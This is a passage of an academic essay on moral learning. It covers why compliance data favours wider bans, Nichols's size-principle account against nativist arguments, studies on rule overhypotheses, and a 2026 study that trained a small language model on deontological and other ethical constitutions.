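Only the survey figures come from data, and the rest are guesses. If witnesses could stop half of the harmful acts and doing so always had some downside, the wait would fall to three weeks. If they could stop only one in a hundred, and stepping in had a downside in only a tenth of those cases, it would rise to about 29 years. But a company recording 10,000 people would collect about 48 cases a day on the middle estimate and one a day on the pessimistic one. Most of these cases would involve minor harms such as rudeness and petty theft, so rarity may not be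 the main obstacle to studying those. The wait for a case about killing would be far longer.

Lapses and kindness would also make some of these cases hard to interpret. A witness who lets a teenager steal a bicycle may think she has a duty to step in but be too frightened, and one who steps in may do so out of kindness, without thinking she has to.

Examples of people allowing more distant harms are easier to find. A man who buys a £3 coffee every morning beside a charity's collecting tin could prevent some harm with the money. If the state recorded the tin and what the charity does, a learner that assumes he never breaks his own norms could, after one purchase, rule out a norm against allowing *any* preventable harm. But most people who think he may buy the coffee also think he must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, and his coffee purchases don't help a learner find the line between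 the two cases.

### The argument that children need innate rules

Children seem to learn such distinctions without anything like this much evidence. The legal scholar John Mikhail explains this with an argument from the "poverty of the stimulus", which the linguist Noam Chomsky had used about grammar:

1. People's moral judgements follow fine distinctions, such as the one between intended and foreseen harm.
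2. Adults rarely teach children these distinctions.
3. The evidence that children do get fits many different rules.
4. So children must have some innate structure that leads them to the right ones.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir agree with much of this in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023). They cite an analysis of conversations between parents and young children that found explicit moral instruction was rare and usually took the form of "no!" or "don't!". Yet children as young as three grasp rules in subtle ways, sometimes after a single episode, and often without anyone telling them where a rule doesn't apply.

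The philosopher Shaun Nichols disputes the last step of Mikhail's argument. In *Rational rules* (2021), he argues that a child can use ordinary statistical reasoning to infer the right rule from sparse evidence. He relies on the *size principle*, according to which the smallest hypothesis that fits the evidence is the most probable, other things being equal.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the probability of this exact series is $(1/6)^{12}$ with the six-sided die and $(1/10)^{12}$ with the ten-sided one. She is therefore about 460 times as likely to have picked the six-sided die as the ten-sided one.

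The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a family has a rule about the garden gate, which keeps the dog in. A narrow rule would forbid opening the gate, and a wide rule would also forbid leaving it open after someone else has opened it. Say there are five ways of opening it and five ways of leaving it open, and that the violations a child hears about are a random sample of whatever the rule forbids. Any particular way of opening the gate then has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the wide one. If the child hears about $n$ violations and all of them are openings,

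$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{narrow})}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{wide})} = \frac{(1/5)^n}{(1/10)^n} = 2^n.$$

If the two rules seemed equally likely at the start, the narrow one is 67 percent likely after one scolding and 97 percent likely after five. The child can infer, without being told, that leaving the gate open is allowed, because if it were forbidden, some of the scoldings would probably have been about that.

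Nichols explains the doctrine of double effect in the same way. In May's example, one child makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm knowing that a classmate will cry. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a rule against intended harm prohibits fewer acts than a rule against foreseen harm. A child who hears only about intended harms should therefore infer the narrower rule.

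This depends on how the examples reach the child. If a parent comments on whatever the child does, and the child often opens the gate but never finds it open, both rules predict the same scoldings, so the ratio stays at one however many scoldings there are.

### Why compliance favours the wider ban

The children in Nichols's account learn from examples labelled as violations. A constraint learner sees only compliance, so the size principle favours the opposite rule.

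Suppose a child in the garden has 20 options, including the five ways of opening the gate and the five ways of leaving it open. The narrow rule permits 15 of them and the wide rule permits ten. The learner records five acts, all of which both rules permit. If the child chooses at random among permitted acts, the wide rule now has the higher likelihood:

$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{wide})}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{narrow})} = \frac{(1/10)^5}{(1/15)^5} = 1.5^5 \approx 7.6.$$

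Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is higher for wider bans for the same reason. Learning from violations therefore gives the smallest ban that covers them all, while learning from compliance gives the largest ban that nobody broke.

The constraint learner can still find the narrow rule, but only if it sees someone leave the gate open, which rules out the wide rule. The child can infer that leaving the gate open is permitted without ever seeing anyone do it.

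### Learning from a single violation

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that the size principle, which also plays a part in how people learn words, can explain moral distinctions. According to Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, participants in these experiments learned a new rule from sample violations. A single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for them to infer an *act-based* rule, which forbids causing the outcome but not allowing it. A *consequence-based* rule forbids both.

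In the gate example, one violation only doubles the odds that the rule is act-based, which is weak support for such a firm conclusion, so the participants presumably expected an act-based rule from the start. A nativist would say this expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it as an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are generally like. If 19 of the 20 rules someone knows are act-based, the odds that a new one is act-based start at 19 to 1, and a single violation raises them to 38 to 1.

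They tested this in three studies by changing which other rules participants had met:

- Some participants learned three consequence-based rules and others learned three act-based ones. The first group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing the outcome.
- Participants who had learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to expect another than those who had learned only one.
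- Participants who had seen laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to read a new rule in that way.

These results show that the expectation responds to evidence, but not where it came from, because an innate bias could also weaken when someone meets enough exceptions. The idea is useful for machines either way. A learner that already knew the form of a hundred rules could learn the next one from very few examples, though it would first need labelled violations of many of the hundred.

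Partington and colleagues ran similar experiments on whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of an unfamiliar rule by members of one of two invented groups. The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds used the statistical evidence to decide whether the rule covered one group or both. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply it to everyone regardless of the evidence. Both adults and children chose the inclusive rule more often than an unbiased statistical model would, so the size principle doesn't fully predict what people infer.

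### Doubts about the statistical account

Nativists object that Nichols's learner starts with too much. It already has the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrongness, as well as a list of candidate rules, and Nichols admits that his theory doesn't explain where the concepts come from. The calculation about the gate was easy because "opening" and "leaving open" were separate categories from the start. A modeller who wants a machine to repeat the calculation has to include those categories in the state. For harm in general, that means deciding how to classify cases such as switching off a ventilator or a hangman carrying out an execution.

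Another objection is that the theory shows only how children *could* learn these rules, not that they do. Nativists usually argue that such learning is improbable rather than impossible. They also think the gate is much too simple a target. Ordinary moral knowledge includes self-defence, duress, provocation, honest mistakes and unreasonable risks, and it is doubtful that anyone could infer all of these from a few scoldings.

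May is more sympathetic, but he points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. People complain about these constantly, so a good theory of moral learning has to explain how people learn wide rules as well as narrow ones. May also suspects that people learn exceptions partly from experience, for example by noticing that nobody gets punished for white lies. The labels in Nichols's account come from what parents and society treat as violations, so a child in an unjust society could reason perfectly and still learn unjust rules.

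On either view, children have far more to work with than a constraint learner does. Nativists think children are born with much of the structure of the rules, while Nichols thinks they have the concepts and are given labelled violations. May suggests that machines might help settle the dispute, since an AI that failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them would be some evidence against Nichols.

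### Sanctions, corrections and explanations

A machine could also learn from labelled violations, which are much more useful than examples of compliance because they are informative even if nobody else was ever tempted. It could learn a good deal about murder from a report of one murder trial, but almost nothing from recordings of a man digging his flower bed.

Occasions for sanctions are fairly common. In the 2018 analysis, participants reported 1,360 immoral acts that they had suffered, witnessed or heard about, which made up 10.3 percent of all responses. But Hofmann and colleagues measured the desire to punish rather than punishment itself. They asked whether the offender should be punished, whether the participant personally wanted to do it, and whether the offender should have to repair the damage. The combined answers averaged 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 6. People often keep such desires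 to themselves, so a machine that monitored actual sanctions would detect fewer sanctions than there are desires to punish.

As Hofmann and colleagues expected, people wanted harsher punishment for acts they thought more wrong. But among acts that participants judged equally wrong, the desire to punish was stronger than average towards strangers and organisations, and weaker towards friends and partners. A learner that used punishment to measure wrongness might conclude that friends are allowed to do things that strangers are not. Watching events directly would distort its measurements further. After allowing for the other factors, the desire to punish averaged 2.47 among people who had witnessed an act and 2.92 among people who had only heard about one.

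Corrections can be more precise than punishments. "Why didn't you shut the gate?" identifies the fault as an omission, so hearing it once rules out the narrow rule, whereas a constraint learner might wait months for a case that separates the two norms. But corrections often don't explain why the act was wrong. If a nurse tells the intruder at the hospital that he can't switch off that ventilator, he doesn't learn whether this is because he would be killing the patient or because the machine isn't his.

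Explanations such as "you promised", "she never agreed to that" or "you did it to hurt him" can supply the kinds of fact that a recording of the present moment omits. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* reports that people estimated that about 25 percent of their daily conversations touch on morality, or 18 percent when they had to estimate it alongside 15 other topics. The paper's title suggests that even 18 percent is too high.

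*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025) sorted 369,161 posts from an online forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One post could contain several types of dilemma. Failures to do something for a friend, relative or partner appeared in 24.0 percent of posts, unintended harm in 22.9 percent and broken promises in 9.0 percent. These percentages don't measure how often such things happen, since people write mainly about cases they are unsure of or have argued over. Such cases are useful to a learner because they are likely to lie near a boundary, but each is described by someone who wants a favourable verdict and chooses which facts to mention.

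Written rules don't mention every act, and under a principle of natural liberty, whatever they don't forbid is permitted. May reports that Nichols thinks people can learn this principle from the way teachers choose their examples. If parents state only prohibitions, a child can reasonably infer that everything else is allowed. By the same reasoning, a child who heard only permissions might infer that everything else is forbidden. Constraint learners get only examples of permitted acts, though their demonstrators aren't choosing them in order to teach. That may be why their designers disagree about unexplained gaps in the examples. Yue and colleagues treat these gaps as permitted, while Papadopoulos and Vouros steer the learner away from them.

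### Training language models on a deontological constitution

A more direct approach is to write the distinctions down and train a model on the text. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues did this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (June 2026), using four constitutions of ten articles each. The deontological constitution covers most of the norms that are hard to express as forbidden states or actions. Article III gives agents special duties to their children and to people they have made promises to, Article V distinguishes intending harm from foreseeing it, and Article VI gives more weight to doing harm than to allowing it. Article IX forbids violating a constraint even to prevent worse violations by others. The other three constitutions represent consequentialism, virtue ethics and a "subordinate" agent that leaves all its ultimate goals to humans.

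The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to be helpful without any regard for safety. They then gave it harmful requests. When asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, for example, it gave more than 35 suggestions. A much larger model criticised each answer according to one constitution and rewrote it over several rounds. The researchers trained a copy of the small model on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. For each constitution, they made a "broad" model, whose safety examples covered many kinds of harm, and two "narrow" models, one with safety examples covering only harassment and the other only illegal acts.

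Over 90 percent of the original model's responses to a standard set of harmful requests were unsafe. All the trained models did much better, and the narrow ones did so even on kinds of harm missing from their training. The worst narrow model gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. Among the broad models, the virtue-ethics one was the safest and the subordinate one the least safe. The deontological and consequentialist models did not differ significantly.

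The researchers also tested whether each model had acquired its own constitution's outlook. They asked it whether it would say each of 360 statements, 90 for each of four outlooks. One deontological statement, for example, expresses a duty to follow certain moral rules without considering the consequences. They then added two rankings to give each model a score from 2 to 8. The first ranked the model's agreement with its own outlook against its agreement with the other three. The second ranked the model against the other models by agreement with that same outlook.

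| Constitution | Score after broad training | Score after narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Del Pinal and colleagues call this scoring method naive, and small changes in agreement can move a model up or down a rank. Still, training on the deontological answers clearly made the model more deontological and less utilitarian, and training on the consequentialist answers had the opposite effect.

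The models acquired different outlooks from answers that mostly agreed about what to do, which a constraint learner could not have done. The deontological and consequentialist answers about the co-worker both refuse to help, so a record of actions alone would be the same for both. The deontological reason for refusing is the co-worker's dignity and the wrong of using people merely as means, while the consequentialist reason is the suffering and mistrust that the rumours would cause.

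The researchers' explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, and later training selects one of them. This seems plausible because 500 answers about harassment contain very little moral theory. If it is right, the model gets most of its deontology from human writing, where moral dilemmas such as drowning children and runaway trolleys appear far more often than in any recording of daily life.

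The test doesn't show whether the deontological model can apply Article VI. All the harmful requests are for help doing harm, which the narrow and wide norms both forbid. The score also treats deontology as one outlook, so a model could get full marks by endorsing strict rules without distinguishing pushing a boulder from failing to block one. Article VI mentions omitting, enabling, redirecting and accelerating, but doesn't specify which of these a doctor does when she switches off a ventilator. A better test would give the model pairs of cases like Bob's two hills, with the same death in each, and check whether its verdicts differ.
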